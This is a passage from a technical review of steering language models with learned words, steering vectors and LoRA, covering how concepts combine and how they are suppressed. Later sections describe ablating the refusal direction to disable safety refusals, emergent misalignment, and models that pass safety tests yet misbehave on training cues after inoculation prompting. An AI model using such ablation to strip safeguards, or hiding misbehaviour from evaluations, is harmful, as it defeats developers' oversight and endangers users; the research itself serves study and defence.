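| Both words together | 81.7 | 84.5% | 4.1 | 23.4% |

For short answers, the learned word and the instruction are effectively tied, with average lengths less than two words apart. The instruction is clearly better for child-friendly answers. The model already connects "simple enough for a child" with many English words, and a plain request can draw on all of them.

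Training with LoRA on short answers of about 40 words unexpectedly made the average answer longer. This happened because the model sometimes repeated the same sentences until it hit the limit of 2,000 tokens, or roughly 1,500 English words. If the other answers averaged 75 words, only about one answer in five would have to repeat this way to produce an average of 346 words.

LoRA's median answer was 75.5 words long, a figure barely affected by the minority of answers that looped. Park and colleagues convert this into a gap closure of 86.9%, although that compares LoRA's median with the other methods' averages. Even LoRA's answers that ended normally tended to be longer than those produced with the learned word, so looping doesn't explain the whole difference.

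Using identical settings for both methods can make the comparison unfair, because a learning rate that suits one embedding may be a bad choice for LoRA's dozens of matrices. Park and colleagues didn't search for settings that suit LoRA, and they say this limits their comparison. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) uses a better design. It tried several learning rates each for LoRA and for an alternative that it calls a shift adapter, and chose the rate for each AxBench concept from results on the other 499. With that tuning, LoRA and the shift adapter performed about equally.

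LoRA's scores also depend on the training loss. *Steer Like the LLM* cites results from earlier work in which switching from the likelihood loss to RePS raised LoRA's AxBench score at layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B from 0.641 to 0.793.

Park and colleagues' results show that a learned word can work where an untuned LoRA fails badly, which has some practical value, but they don't show that a word is stronger than fine-tuning. For child-friendliness, the word scores 0.4 points higher on a ten-point scale, with one training run per method, and better LoRA settings could easily reverse that.

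The last row of the table shows the results for requests that used both words. The answers stayed fairly short but lost most of their child-friendliness, even though the two qualities don't conflict. Park and colleagues had trained the words separately, so the two had never appeared together.

### Learning the word from examples in the prompt

A prompt can also teach a model a new word without training. Hewitt and colleagues wrote one that introduces "~foo" as an unfamiliar word and illustrates it with ten questions, each with an accepted and a rejected answer, from which the model must infer the meaning. The table shows gap closure for five of their seven simple concepts, with the trained word for comparison.

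| Concept | Trained word, Gemma 3 4B | Ten examples, Gemma 3 4B | Ten examples, Gemini 2.5 Flash | Ten examples, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single sentence | 98% | 71% | 82% | 90% |
| Use of "like" | 103% | 13% | 140% | 83% |
| Flattery | 103% | 30% | 109% | 107% |
| Refusal | 95% | 67% | 110% | 109% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 49% | 41% | 40% |
| Average | 101% | 46% | 96% | 86% |

The right comparison for Gemma's 46% is the trained word's average of 101% on the same five concepts. The trained word averaged 92% over all seven concepts, but that average includes long text, on which it did badly and which the test with ten examples left out.

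Training helps Gemma a great deal, but the trained word was learned from 2,100 examples, while the prompt had only ten. The difference also reflects Gemma's size more than learning from examples in general. Gemini 2.5 Flash nearly matches the trained word's average without any training, and it beats the word on "like", flattery and refusal. The exception is wrong answers, where the Gemini models do worse than Gemma. They may be reluctant to give false answers, or they may not have noticed that the accepted answers were wrong.

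Hewitt and colleagues also compared the two approaches on three other concepts. This time they put five examples in the prompt and trained three words together. The figures are the share of answers that showed the requested concept.

| Concept | Five examples | Trained word |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter than the model's usual answer | 92% | 74% |
| More numbers than usual | 98% | 97% |
| More probable according to Gemini than usual | 28% | 67% |

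Examples work better than the trained word for shortness and about equally well for numbers. The trained word works better only for the third concept, higher probability under another model, which is also the only one people would struggle to put into words. This pattern isn't apparent from five sample answers, but training can pick up on patterns too subtle to spot in so few.

It isn't clear how much of this pattern the third word captured. When the researchers asked for a short answer using the trained word for shortness, Gemini rated 72% of the answers as more probable, compared with 67% when they asked for probable answers. The word for probable answers also made 63% of answers shorter, so much of its success may come from brevity. Hewitt and colleagues point out that brevity can't explain all of it, because a request for answers that were both probable and numerical produced short ones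 only 4% of the time. But only 24% of those answers were more probable, so this is weak evidence that the word captured probability itself.

### Training a word and a vector on the same answers

None of these experiments settles whether a learned word is stronger or weaker than a trained steering vector. That would take a test that trains both on the same answers, with the same loss and the same model, and such tests are very rare.

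Radevski and colleagues come closest to comparing the two methods directly. They found that a learned word is about as effective as a written instruction for a single behaviour, and that difference-in-means vectors failed almost completely when the model had to follow two or three instructions at once. However, they trained the words but computed the vectors from average activations. The trait scores above show how much training alone can improve a vector, so we can't tell how much of the words' advantage comes from training and how much from entering the model as words.

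Bao and colleagues provide less direct evidence. They compared a vector added to four prompt tokens with an ordinary vector that changes every position. Like a learned word, the four-token vector acts only through attention. They trained both versions on the same data with each loss, and the four-token vector had the higher overall score in all six comparisons. So acting only through the prompt doesn't seem to be a serious handicap when the score also counts fluency and relevance. But the four-token vector enters partway through the model, while a learned word starts at the input and is processed by every layer. Only a direct comparison could show whether starting at the input helps or hurts.

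## Combining concepts with each other and with ordinary words

People often want an answer to meet several requirements, such as being short, in French and free of flattery. A user can request all of these in a written prompt because the model learned from its training text how words such as "and" and "not" work. A learned word appears in a prompt like any other word, so the model may be able to apply the same grammar to it. People usually combine steering vectors by adding them, but a model doesn't encounter such sums when it trains on ordinary text.

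It is plausible, but not certain, that learned words combine better than steering vectors. A trained embedding may differ too much from ordinary words for the usual grammar to work. Attention weights also sum to 1, so more attention to one learned word leaves less for another. Park and colleagues trained one word for short answers and another for child-friendly answers. Each worked separately, but when a request used both, the answers lost most of their child-friendliness.

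### How summed vectors interfere

Suppose concept A has the steering vector (1, 0) and concept B has (−0.6, 0.8). Both vectors have length 1, but they point partly in opposite directions, with a cosine of −0.6. Their sum is (0.4, 0.8). The dot product with each original vector gives the push that each concept receives:

- A: 0.4 × 1 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.4
- B: 0.4 × (−0.6) + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.4

Each concept gets only 40% of the push it would get alone. Multiplying both vectors by 2.5 restores the full push, but their sum is then (1, 2), which has length 2.24. The activation therefore moves more than twice as far as it would with either vector alone, and large moves ruin the text.

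Unequal lengths make the problem worse. If A's vector is twice as long, the sum is (1.4, 0.8) and its component along B is 1.4 × (−0.6) + 0.8 × 0.8 = −0.2, so steering towards both concepts pushes the activation slightly away from B.

One possible repair is to remove the overlap by subtracting from B's vector the part that lies along A's. That leaves (0, 0.8), and the new sum is (1, 0.8). A then gets its full push of 1, but B gets almost none (−0.6 + 0.64 = 0.04).

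Steering vectors for different concepts can point in partly similar or opposite directions. *ORBIT* (Ghasemi, Ziashahabi and colleagues, 2026) reports cosines between vectors for five tones of voice in Llama-3.2-3B, ranging from −0.45 for "concise" and "expert" to 0.46 for "casual" and "empathetic". When the cosine is positive, each vector adds to the other's effect, so their sum steers too strongly. For personality traits, the longest vector at one layer was 2.8 times the length of the shortest, and the trait with the longest vector changed from layer to layer.

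### One word in many sentences

Hewitt and colleagues trained their words in a single sentence, "Give me a ~concept answer," and then tested them in other sentences. They used five of their simple concepts: single sentences, "like", flattery, refusal and wrong answers. The new requests included "Answer in a ~concept manner", requests for an answer that is *not* ~concept, and requests for two concepts at once. They also trained a second set of words in many different sentences, with and without the penalty on the embedding's norm. The table shows average gap closure, except in the rows with negation, which use a different calculation.

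| Request | One training sentence | Many sentences | Many sentences, norm penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original sentence | 101% | 94% | 106% |
| One concept, varied wording | 75% | 96% | 105% |
| One concept, negated | 76% | 89% | 91% |
| Two concepts | 52% | 76% | 54% |
| Two concepts, with negation | 80% | 76% | 89% |

Words trained in one sentence lose about a quarter of their effect when the wording changes, so their embeddings are partly tied to that sentence. They lose about half when two are used together. Some of that loss is unavoidable because certain concepts conflict, such as refusing a question and answering it wrongly, which a model can't easily do at once.

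For the second set, Hewitt and colleagues wrote ten positive sentences and six negative ones. In the negative examples they swapped the chosen and rejected responses, so that "not ~flattery" came with an ordinary answer. No training sentence contained two learned words, though some joined a learned word to an ordinary one, as in "both natural and ~concept". The score for pairs still rose from 52% to 76%. However, these words were also trained for about ten times as many steps, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of longer training from that of varied sentences.

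The norm penalty brought the score for pairs back down to 54%, although it raised the score in every other row. Hewitt and colleagues conclude that the penalty generally helps. The overall average did rise from 86% to 89%, but it hides the large drop for pairs. That drop matters because the penalty was meant to help with general use, which often involves combining words. One possible explanation is that context has less influence on a longer embedding, which may help a word keep its meaning next to another learned word, but the experiment doesn't test this.

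The scores for negation look better than they are because Hewitt and colleagues score a negated concept by subtracting the gap closure from 100%. A model that ignored the word would therefore score 100%. A score of 76% means that a request for an answer that is *not* flattering, for example, still moved the model 24% of the way towards the trained behaviour. Training on negative sentences cut that shift to about 10%. When a request combines one concept with the negation of another, a model that ignored both words would score 0% on the first and 100% on the second, for an average of 50%. The 80% for pairs with negation therefore doesn't show that they are easier than plain pairs. Reliable negation would be useful because a single word could then elicit or suppress its concept, as Sastre and Rosá tried with their word for hallucinations.

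### Training three words together

Researchers can train words on combinations of concepts instead of hoping that separately trained words will combine. Hewitt and colleagues did this with their words for answers that are shorter, contain more numbers, or are more probable according to Gemini. These goals partly conflict, since shorter answers tend to contain fewer numbers.

The training data began as ordinary answers, which Gemini edited to be shorter or more numerical. For the third concept, many answers were sampled, and those whose log-probability per byte was at least 0.03 higher were kept. Each answer was then checked for the other concepts. If a short answer was also numerical, it became an example for "short", "numerical" and "short, numerical". Sixty of the examples showed all three concepts.

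The baseline is a prompt containing five examples of the requested combination. For each requested concept, the table shows the share of answers that contain it. The score is the harmonic mean of those shares.

| Requested | Method | Shorter | More numbers | More probable | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short, numerical | Five examples | 42% | 89% | – | 0.57 |
| | Learned words | 40% | 89% | – | 0.55 |
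| Short, probable | Five examples | 83% | – | 61% | 0.70 |
| | Learned words | 66% | – | 74% | 0.70 |
| Numerical, probable | Five examples | – | 96% | 11% | 0.20 |
| | Learned words | – | 77% | 24% | 0.37 |
| All three | Five examples | 40% | 87% | 24% | 0.39 |
| | Learned words | 39% | 47% | 67% | 0.48 |

When all three concepts are requested, the learned words score 0.48 and the five examples score 0.39. The share of answers that met all three requirements is lower than these scores. With the learned words, only 39% of the answers were shorter, so at most 39% could have met all three, and the real figure may be much lower. With the five examples, the limit is 24%.

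The five examples do slightly better than the learned words for short, numerical answers and about as well for short, probable ones. When the request asks for all three, the examples also produce extra numbers almost twice as often. The learned words lead there only because more of their answers are probable, which happens mainly when the request also asks for a short answer. Without "short", the share of probable answers falls from 67% to 24%.

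Both the words and the prompts had examples of every combination in training. The experiment therefore shows that several embeddings can be trained to work together, but not that the model can use them in combinations that were absent from training.

### A trained word for "and"

Radevski and colleagues tested new combinations of 15 behaviours that a program can check, in four groups: language, length in words, capitalisation and number of sentences. They first trained a word for each behaviour to reproduce the effect of a written instruction, then froze those words and trained one more, a special "and". The model received a question followed by, for example, the word for Spanish, the new "and" and the word for a length of 10 to 50 words. Training adjusted only the embedding of "and", to match the model's next-token probabilities to those it produced when given both instructions in writing.

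They wanted "and" to represent combination in general rather than any one behaviour, so they added a penalty for similarity to the behaviour words:

loss = KL + 0.5 × (the sum over behaviours b of cos²(e_and, e_b))

Here KL is the divergence between the two sets of probabilities, e_and is the embedding of "and", and e_b is the embedding of behaviour b. The penalty is zero if e_and is perpendicular to every e_b.

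The training pairs for "and" came from 11 behaviours. The other four (German, title case, 70–90 words and three sentences) had their own trained words, but "and" had never appeared with them. The table gives results for Qwen3-8B on familiar pairs, on new pairs with at least one of these four behaviours, and on new triples. An answer counts only if it meets every requirement. Each figure is an average over all orders of the behaviours, and the order gap is the average difference between the best and worst order.

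| Method | Familiar pairs | New pairs | New triples | Order gap, pairs | Order gap, triples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summed vectors | 1.6% | 0.5% | 0.1% | – | – |
| Merged LoRA | 81.5% | 44.8% | 17.6% | – | – |
| Written instructions | 90.7% | 71.8% | 54.0% | 7.8 | 18.1 |
| Words side by side | 81.3% | 62.1% | 33.2% | 25.3 | 55.8 |
| Words with ordinary "and" | 82.9% | 66.4% | 47.1% | 12.9 | 40.7 |
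| Words with trained "and" | 90.9% | 76.9% | 59.5% | 5.3 | 25.5 |
| Trained "and" plus instructions | 92.2% | 76.3% | 62.9% | 4.4 | 15.2 |

Performance drops from familiar to new pairs mostly because the new pairs involve harder behaviours. Performance with written instructions, which involve no training on pairs, drops as well. Title case is especially awkward in German, which already has its own rule about capital letters.

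Learned words placed side by side perform worse than written instructions, by about 10 points for new pairs and 21 for new triples. Joining them with the ordinary word "and" helps, particularly for triples, so the model can apply some of its existing grammar to them. But they outperform written instructions only when joined with the trained "and".

LoRA's performance drops more when behaviours are combined. Radevski and colleagues trained a separate correction for each behaviour, then merged them with DARE, which randomly drops some of the numbers in each correction, scales up the rest and averages the results. The merged corrections did reasonably well on familiar pairs of behaviours but met both requirements for fewer than half of the new pairs.

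The order of learned words matters a great deal. With no "and" between them, the best and worst orders of three words differ by 56 percentage points on average. The trained "and" reduces this gap to 25.5 points, which is still larger than the gap for written instructions. Testing different orders can help, since the best order raises accuracy on new triples from 59.5% to 70.7%.

How much the similarity penalty helps, which Radevski and colleagues call critical, depends on how the embedding of "and" starts out. When the embedding started from the ordinary word "and", the penalty raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy on new pairs from 55.2% to 70.8%. When it started from zero, their standard choice, the penalty raised accuracy only from 66.9% to 69.1%. With that starting point, changing the penalty weight to 0.25 or 1.0 gave worse results than no penalty.

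The lead that learned words have over instructions with Qwen3-8B also does not hold for every model. Among the seven smaller models tested, learned words scored higher than instructions on new pairs by 5.1 points with Qwen3-8B and 2.6 with one Llama model, scored 2.5 points lower with Gemma, and came within a point of instructions with the other four. With Qwen3-14B, they scored 3 points higher on pairs and 6.6 higher on triples.

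Using learned words and written instructions together is more reliable. In all seven smaller models, the combination beat instructions alone, by 0.3 to 9.6 points for new pairs and by 2.4 to 12.7 points for new triples. Radevski and colleagues conclude that the two complement each other. However, the combined request also states every requirement twice, so repetition may explain some of the gain, and they did not test repeating the written instructions.

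The trained "and" worked less well in a trial with four behaviours, where Qwen3-14B had to answer in the data format JSON and meet three other requirements. The model succeeded 64.4% of the time with instructions, 53.5% with learned words and 67.5% with both. With learned words alone, its success rate varied by up to 60 percentage points depending on the order.

### Better ways to combine vectors

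The 0.5% result for summed vectors is weak evidence about what vectors can do, because Radevski and colleagues tested combinations at only one layer and one strength. They added difference-in-means vectors at layer 10, each with a strength of 3, which they had chosen by testing single behaviours. Adding two vectors at that strength produced broken text, with an average quality of 1.1 on a scale from 1 to 5.

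The vectors may also have been too weak to produce each behaviour reliably on its own. In *Steer Like the LLM*, a fixed vector at one layer got Gemma-2-9B to follow only 13% of formatting instructions. If two behaviours each succeed 13% of the time, independently of each other, both will succeed in less than 2% of answers, even if the vectors don't interfere.

Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026) tested vectors more fairly in *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*. They made difference-in-means vectors for writing styles such as rhetorical questions, rhyme and a formal tone, and tuned the layer and strength of each one separately. They then combined the vectors in pairs. The table shows how many points each style lost on average compared with using its vector alone, and how coherent the text was. Both scores are out of 100, and they treat text that scores below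 75 for coherence as partly incoherent.

| How the two vectors were combined | Qwen2.5-7B: style | Coherence | Llama-3.1-8B: style | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap removed, then summed | −28.5 | 36.8 | −15.7 | 56.0 |
| Each at its own layer | −26.6 | 40.5 | −18.9 | 47.7 |
| Average of the tuned vectors | −29.9 | 47.9 | −19.9 | 65.0 |
| Average at equal length, layer 16 | −40.1 | 97.0 | −25.7 | 94.5 |
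| Average at equal length, layer 20 | −20.1 | 75.9 | −22.7 | 87.6 |

Every method weakened the styles by at least 15 points, and only the last two kept the text coherent. The first and third methods apply only when both vectors work best at the same layer; otherwise each vector goes to its own layer. When Subbiah and colleagues combined up to four vectors on emails and summaries, the styles became weaker still, and with most methods they disappeared. This is partly because the best strength depends on the number of vectors. With the equal-length methods, adding more vectors made the text more coherent, which left room to increase the strength, but an operator would have to tune it again for every new combination.

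Adding each vector at a different layer is a common way to limit interference. *SYNC* (Wicaksana, Qorib and colleagues, 2026) chooses the layers again for each token. It measures how closely the activations at every layer have recently pointed along each vector, compared with the usual level, then adds each vector at the layer where its concept stands out most from the others. The paper tests this on Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B with one group of four unwanted traits, including power-seeking, and another of three, including sycophancy.

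Wicaksana and colleagues scored each method by how fast a trait increased with steering strength. Their method beat both averaged vectors and fixed separate layers in 21 of 28 comparisons, 15 of them statistically significant. For power-seeking in Llama, using difference-in-means vectors, the scores were 0.03 for averaging, 0.22 for fixed layers and 0.37 for their method of changing layers. Averaging is a weak baseline because, with four vectors, it cuts each one to a quarter of its strength. The comparison with fixed layers is fairer, though their method also steers the prompt at every layer, which may account for some of the gain. For sycophancy, their method usually did worse than one of the others.

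The best results come from rotating activations instead of adding to them. Ghasemi and colleagues first find a small subspace that contains the directions of all the requested concepts. At each token, the program checks which concepts the activation h points away from and gives each one a weight:

gₖ = max(0, −h · bₖ)

Here bₖ is the unit vector in the direction of concept k. A concept that the activation already points towards gets a weight of 0. The program then rotates the part of h inside the subspace towards the weighted sum of the directions and leaves the rest of h unchanged. A small extra push helps with concepts that are barely present.

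The table shows results for three concepts at once, drawn from deception, evil, humour, empathy and sycophancy. A language model rated each concept from 0 to 10. For each combination, Ghasemi and colleagues adjusted the strength of the summed vectors, stopping before the text became incoherent.

| Model | Traits: unsteered | Summed | Rotated | Tones: unsteered | Summed | Rotated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
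| Llama-3.2-3B | 1.92 | 2.33 | 3.75 | 5.22 | 5.49 | 5.79 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.79 | 1.84 | 3.18 | 5.21 | 5.62 | 5.59 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.86 | 2.21 | 3.83 | 5.16 | 5.74 | 5.65 |

Rotation has a large advantage over summed vectors for traits but almost none for tones. Some of that advantage is unrelated to combining concepts, since rotation also did better with a single trait. In Llama-3.2-3B, rotation raised the average score by 2.56 points for one trait and 1.83 for three, keeping about 70% of its effect. Summed vectors raised it by 1.26 points for one trait and 0.41 for three, keeping about a third. Rotation therefore seems to reduce interference. But unlike the summed vectors, it acts at every layer, and steering at every layer also made fixed vectors competitive with prompts in *Steer Like the LLM*. Ghasemi and colleagues suspect that acting at every layer explains rotation's success with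 traits such as deception.

Tuned vectors can thus combine much better than you would expect from the 0.5% figure, although they usually lose strength. None of these three studies compares the combinations with a written prompt or with learned words, so they don't show which approach combines best.

### Combining skills

A model can already produce styles and formats. *Skill Neologisms* (Berthon, Astorga and van der Schaar, 2026) tested whether learned words can also combine when they stand for new skills. Each "word" is a sequence of 20 trained embeddings.

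Researchers first taught a small Qwen model seven operations on strings of digits, such as sorting them or adding 1 to each, and had it apply up to three in sequence. They then froze the model and trained words for two new operations. One moves every digit a place to the right and brings the last digit to the front, so 472 becomes 247. The other replaces odd digits with 0 and even digits with 1, so 247 becomes 110. The training examples combined each new operation with all but one of the operations in the test set, and the test combined it with the one left out.

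LoRA, prompt tuning and the new words were all nearly perfect on familiar pairs. On pairs with the missing operation, LoRA did worst and only the new words did consistently well, averaging 72% accuracy for the first operation and 85% for the second. The comparison with prompt tuning is the most informative because both methods trained 20 embeddings on the same data. Prompt tuning puts them at the start of the input, while a learned word replaces the operation's name. The embeddings' position therefore seems to affect how well they combine, which supports the idea that a model can treat a learned word as part of its usual language.

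Accuracy on new pairs also depended on the training data. It was 36% when the examples for the second operation contained no other operations, 60% with examples of up to two operations, and 85% with up to three. In a test with one missing operation, accuracy on new pairs fell once a word had more than 20 embeddings, though it stayed nearly perfect on familiar pairs. Berthon and colleagues suggest that a shorter word has less room to memorise particular combinations and so has to capture the skill itself.

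The two new words also worked together, although they had never appeared in the same training example. They did much better than prompts with up to 100 examples of each operation. This result was better than the one Park and colleagues got with their two words, possibly because Berthon and colleagues had trained each word alongside many other operations.

They repeated the test in ordinary language with Llama-3.2-3B. The model had to write a short text that used two forms of argument, modus ponens ("if P then Q; P; therefore Q") and statistical syllogism (inferring that something probably has a property because most things of its kind do). They trained a word for each form on 300 examples that never included the other form. Given both words together, the model usually wrote both arguments, but after LoRA or prompt tuning on one form, it usually wrote only that form.

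Berthon and colleagues' claim that LoRA corrections can't be combined without further training is too strong. They didn't try merging the corrections, and merged corrections handled most of the familiar pairs in Radevski and colleagues' test. The language test also covers only one pair of skills and 50 requests, and every prompt included a definition and an example of both skills.

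## Suppressing a concept

Suppressing a concept can mean reducing a behaviour on request, removing a direction from the model's activations, or keeping the model from acquiring a behaviour in training. A user who asks for no flattery wants only the reduced behaviour, and the model's ability to flatter is unchanged. Removing a direction takes information away from the later layers, whatever the user asks for. Developers need to keep a model from acquiring a behaviour when it would learn both something useful and something harmful from the fine-tuning data.

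### Telling a model what not to do

A written prohibition usually names the thing it prohibits, and models often break it. Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, measured how often Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct ignored an instruction not to use a particular word. Each of the 2,500 prompts had one natural answer, such as "Paris" for the capital of France. If P₀ is the probability of that answer without the prohibition, this curve fits the chance that the model gives it anyway:

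p = σ(−2.95 + 2.76 P₀)

The result is 5% when P₀ is close to 0 and 45% when it is close to 1, so the instruction is least reliable when P₀ is high, which is when the user most needs it.

When a model uses a word it was told not to mention, Rana's measurements suggest that the instruction usually lowered the word's probability, but by too little. Where P₀ was at least 0.8, the average reduction was 0.90 in successes and 0.19 in failures. A popular explanation for the failures is that naming the word makes the model more likely to use it, just as trying not to think of a white bear brings one to mind. *Don't Think of the White Bear* (2025) calls this "ironic rebound" and suggests that a model must activate a representation of X to follow "do not mention X". Rana's measurements suggest that this explains only a minority of failures, since the instruction raised the word's probability in 27%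 of them, and also in 13% of successes.

A request that negates a learned word also puts the concept into the text. Sastre and Rosá tested such requests with their word for hallucinations, which they had trained only on definitions. They had Llama 3.1 8B answer 1,000 HotpotQA questions, which require combining several facts, without reference material. They varied only the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions). Another model sorted the answers, and precision is the share of attempted answers that were correct.

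| System prompt | Correct | Hallucinated | No answer | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 25.1% | 28.7% | 46.2% | 46.7% |
| "Do not generate" + learned word | 17.6% | 21.9% | 60.5% | 44.6% |
| "Generate" + learned word | 16.5% | 31.2% | 52.3% | 34.6% |
| "Do not generate hallucinations" | 15.5% | 19.1% | 65.4% | 44.8% |
| Same, plus all the definitions | 17.5% | 21.6% | 60.9% | 44.8% |

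Negating the word cut hallucinated answers by 6.8 points, but it also cut correct answers by 7.5, because the model answered fewer questions. Withholding the same number of answers at random would have left 18.4% correct and 21.1% hallucinated, slightly better than the actual result. Sastre and Rosá suggest that the model can't predict which of its answers will be wrong, so an instruction to avoid hallucinations mostly makes it withhold more answers. The plain English instruction produced even fewer hallucinations than the learned word, with about the same precision.

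Asserting the word raised hallucinations by only 2.5 points, which could be chance with 1,000 questions. Precision fell much more, to 34.6%, which is better evidence that the word affects hallucination in both directions.

The recasting experiment shows more clearly what a negated word suppresses. The model played an English teacher responding to 306 answers, 215 of them containing mistakes, based on the writing of Uruguayan schoolchildren. A recast corrects a mistake without comment, while an explicit correction points it out. Sastre and Rosá classified the model's responses by hand.

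| Instruction | Recast | Explicit correction | No correction | Corrected an answer with no mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.3% | 23.7% | 53.0% | 7.7% |
| Use the learned word | 62.3% | 26.0% | 11.6% | 53.8% |
| Avoid the learned word | 20.5% | 7.9% | 71.6% | 2.2% |
| Use "recasting" | 16.7% | 78.1% | 5.1% | 70.3% |
| Use "recasting", plus definitions | 94.0% | 5.6% | 0.5% | 90.1% |

Sastre and Rosá report that negating the word reduces recasting, but the number of responses with recasts fell only from 50 to 44. Explicit corrections, which the word was not supposed to cover, fell from 51 to 17. The model seems to have treated "avoid this technique" as a request not to correct the child at all. The word therefore elicits recasts more precisely than it suppresses them.

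The learned word does elicit them far better than the English term, which mostly produced explicit corrections. The full definitions worked better still, but with them in the prompt, the model also corrected nine in ten answers that had no mistake. It asked the required follow-up question only 63% of the time, compared with 98% for the learned word.

Negation may be imprecise partly because of training on definitions. In Hewitt and colleagues' tests, negation became more reliable when the training examples included negated requests.

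### Subtracting a vector or removing a direction

The obvious way to suppress a concept with a steering vector is to subtract the vector instead of adding it. *Controllable LLM Reasoning via Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) did this throughout generation with an autoencoder feature for checking an answer from several angles. This partly suppressed the behavior, reducing such checks from 13 to 9 per response on competition mathematics.

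Subtracting a concept's vector can also promote unrelated words. If the vector raises the score of "publisher" and happens to lower the score of "breakpoints", subtracting it lowers the score of "publisher" and raises that of "breakpoints". *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) reports this problem with a publishing concept, in a model designed so that each concept makes a separate contribution to the output scores. The remedy was to subtract only the positive contributions, which leaves the scores of words such as "breakpoints" unchanged.

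*Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors* (2026) gives examples in which subtracting a steering vector promotes its concept and adding the vector suppresses it, so an operator has to check the effect on the output.

Directional ablation removes the concept's direction instead of subtracting a fixed amount. If v is a vector of length 1, then:

h′ = h − (h · v)v

The formula subtracts the activation's component along v, so the result has no component along v, whatever h is. For example, if h = (3, 1) and v = (1, 0), then h · v = 3 and h′ = (3, 1) − 3(1, 0) = (0, 1).

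Arditi, Obeso and colleagues made the method well known with *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024). They computed a difference-in-means vector from harmful and harmless requests, then ablated its direction at every layer and position. Chat models that had refused nearly all harmful requests then refused far fewer. Adding the direction made the models refuse harmless requests. This is strong evidence that the direction has a causal role in refusal, and shows how easily someone with access to the activations can disable a safeguard.

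Ablation does not necessarily delete everything the model represents about refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal and found that they differed. For example, refusals on safety grounds were more similar to one another than to refusals due to a lack of ability. Steering along any of these directions had much the same effect on behaviour, but other components of refusal remained after ablation.

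A further problem is that zero may not mean "concept absent". In the earlier two-entry example, activations averaged (3, 1) with the concept and (1, 1) without it, so ablation sends both to (0, 1), which is typical of neither. Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024), in *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function*, correct this by moving the activation to the average for text without the concept. If m is that average, the formula for complete suppression becomes:

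h′ = h − (h · v)v + (m · v)v

The table compares the three operations, subtracting 2v in the first.

| Original activation | Subtraction | Ablation | Marshall and colleagues' correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1), concept absent | (−1, 1) | (0, 1) | (1, 1) |
| (3, 1), concept present | (1, 1) | (0, 1) | (1, 1) |
| (5, 1), concept very strong | (3, 1) | (0, 1) | (1, 1) |

Subtraction works only on the middle row. It pushes the first activation too far and leaves the third with as much of the concept as an ordinary example. The correction works on all three rows and doesn't change an activation that is already typical of text without the concept.

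Marshall and colleagues tested their corrected version of ablation on refusal in ten models. In one of them, a recurrent network rather than a transformer, plain ablation produced nonsense, while the corrected version produced coherent text. In Llama 3 8B, the correction also made refusal depend more on the chosen strength and less on the prompt. Control was still imperfect, which they suggest may be because the vectors are flawed or because ablation doesn't erase all the information.

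### Trained vectors compared with written prohibitions

RePS, the preference loss that Wu and colleagues introduced, already trains steering vectors for suppression. Its second term, which favours the ordinary answer, uses a one-sided form of ablation:

h′ = h − max(0, h · v)v

This leaves an activation alone if it already points away from the concept. (The formula is for a vector of length 1; Wu and colleagues write it for any length.)

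The suppression test used everyday instructions, rewritten so that the answers would naturally contain an AxBench concept. The goal was to keep that concept out. AxBench's concept rating was reversed, so an answer without the concept gets 2, and the ratings for relevance and fluency stayed the same. For the prompting baseline, GPT-4o mini wrote a system prompt telling the model to avoid the concept. The table gives overall scores out of 2.

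| Method | Gemma-2-2B, layer 10 | Gemma-2-9B, layer 20 | Gemma-3-12B | Gemma-3-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 1.397 | 1.447 | 1.297 | 1.258 |
| Vector, likelihood loss | 1.211 | 1.154 | 0.912 | 0.940 |
| Vector, RePS | 1.205 | 1.100 | 1.035 | 1.031 |

Prompting works best on every model. The preference loss helps only on the two Gemma 3 models, even though its training includes suppression. That may be partly because Wu and colleagues trained with one-sided ablation but tested by subtracting the vector, which has the drawbacks described above. They don't report a score for the model without any suppression, so the scores rank the methods but don't measure how much of the concept each one removed.

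In adversarial tests, where the user's text tries to override the developer's instructions, trained vectors were generally more robust than written prohibitions. Bao and colleagues report a better balance between robustness and general ability when a vector acts only on the prompt.

### Keeping a model from learning a behaviour

Fine-tuning on a narrow set of harmful examples, such as reckless advice about extreme sports, can make a model behave badly on unrelated questions, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Deleting the harmful examples would prevent it, but those examples may also contain something the developer wants the model to learn.

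One way to suppress an unwanted trait is to induce it artificially during training, so that the weights need to change less to produce it. In preventative steering, the developer adds the trait's steering vector while fine-tuning the model on data that shows the trait. Once the vector is removed after training, the model shows the trait less than it would have otherwise.

In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) tested preventative steering on three models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. Ordinary fine-tuning on examples of sycophancy or hallucination raised those traits from 4–34% to 89–100%. With the strongest preventative steering they tried, sycophancy still reached 28–76% and hallucination 70–95%, so the method was only a partial defence here. Subtracting the vector during generation kept both traits below 6%, but that test used the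 original models, without the harmful fine-tuning, so it doesn't show that subtraction is better.

Inoculation prompting provides the outside help in words. The developer trains the model with a system prompt such as "You give dangerous extreme sports advice" and leaves it out at deployment. Anthropic has used the method in training Claude models. Its weakness is that a user can type the same sentence. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, found that models trained this way could look safe on standard tests and still misbehave when the prompt contained cues from training. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that prompts bring back more of the behaviour when their activations are closer to those of the inoculation prompt.

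### A label that users cannot type

In November 2026, Africa and Holmes replaced the English label with a learned word. They call the method neologism inoculation prompting, and it has three stages:

1. Train the new word on the frozen model, using their questions about matched pairs of answers.
2. Freeze the word and fine-tune the model with LoRA. The word is the entire system prompt for the harmful examples. The other half of the training set has ordinary system prompts and clean answers.
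3. Delete the word's rows from the embedding table and output matrix before deployment. No typed text can then produce that token.

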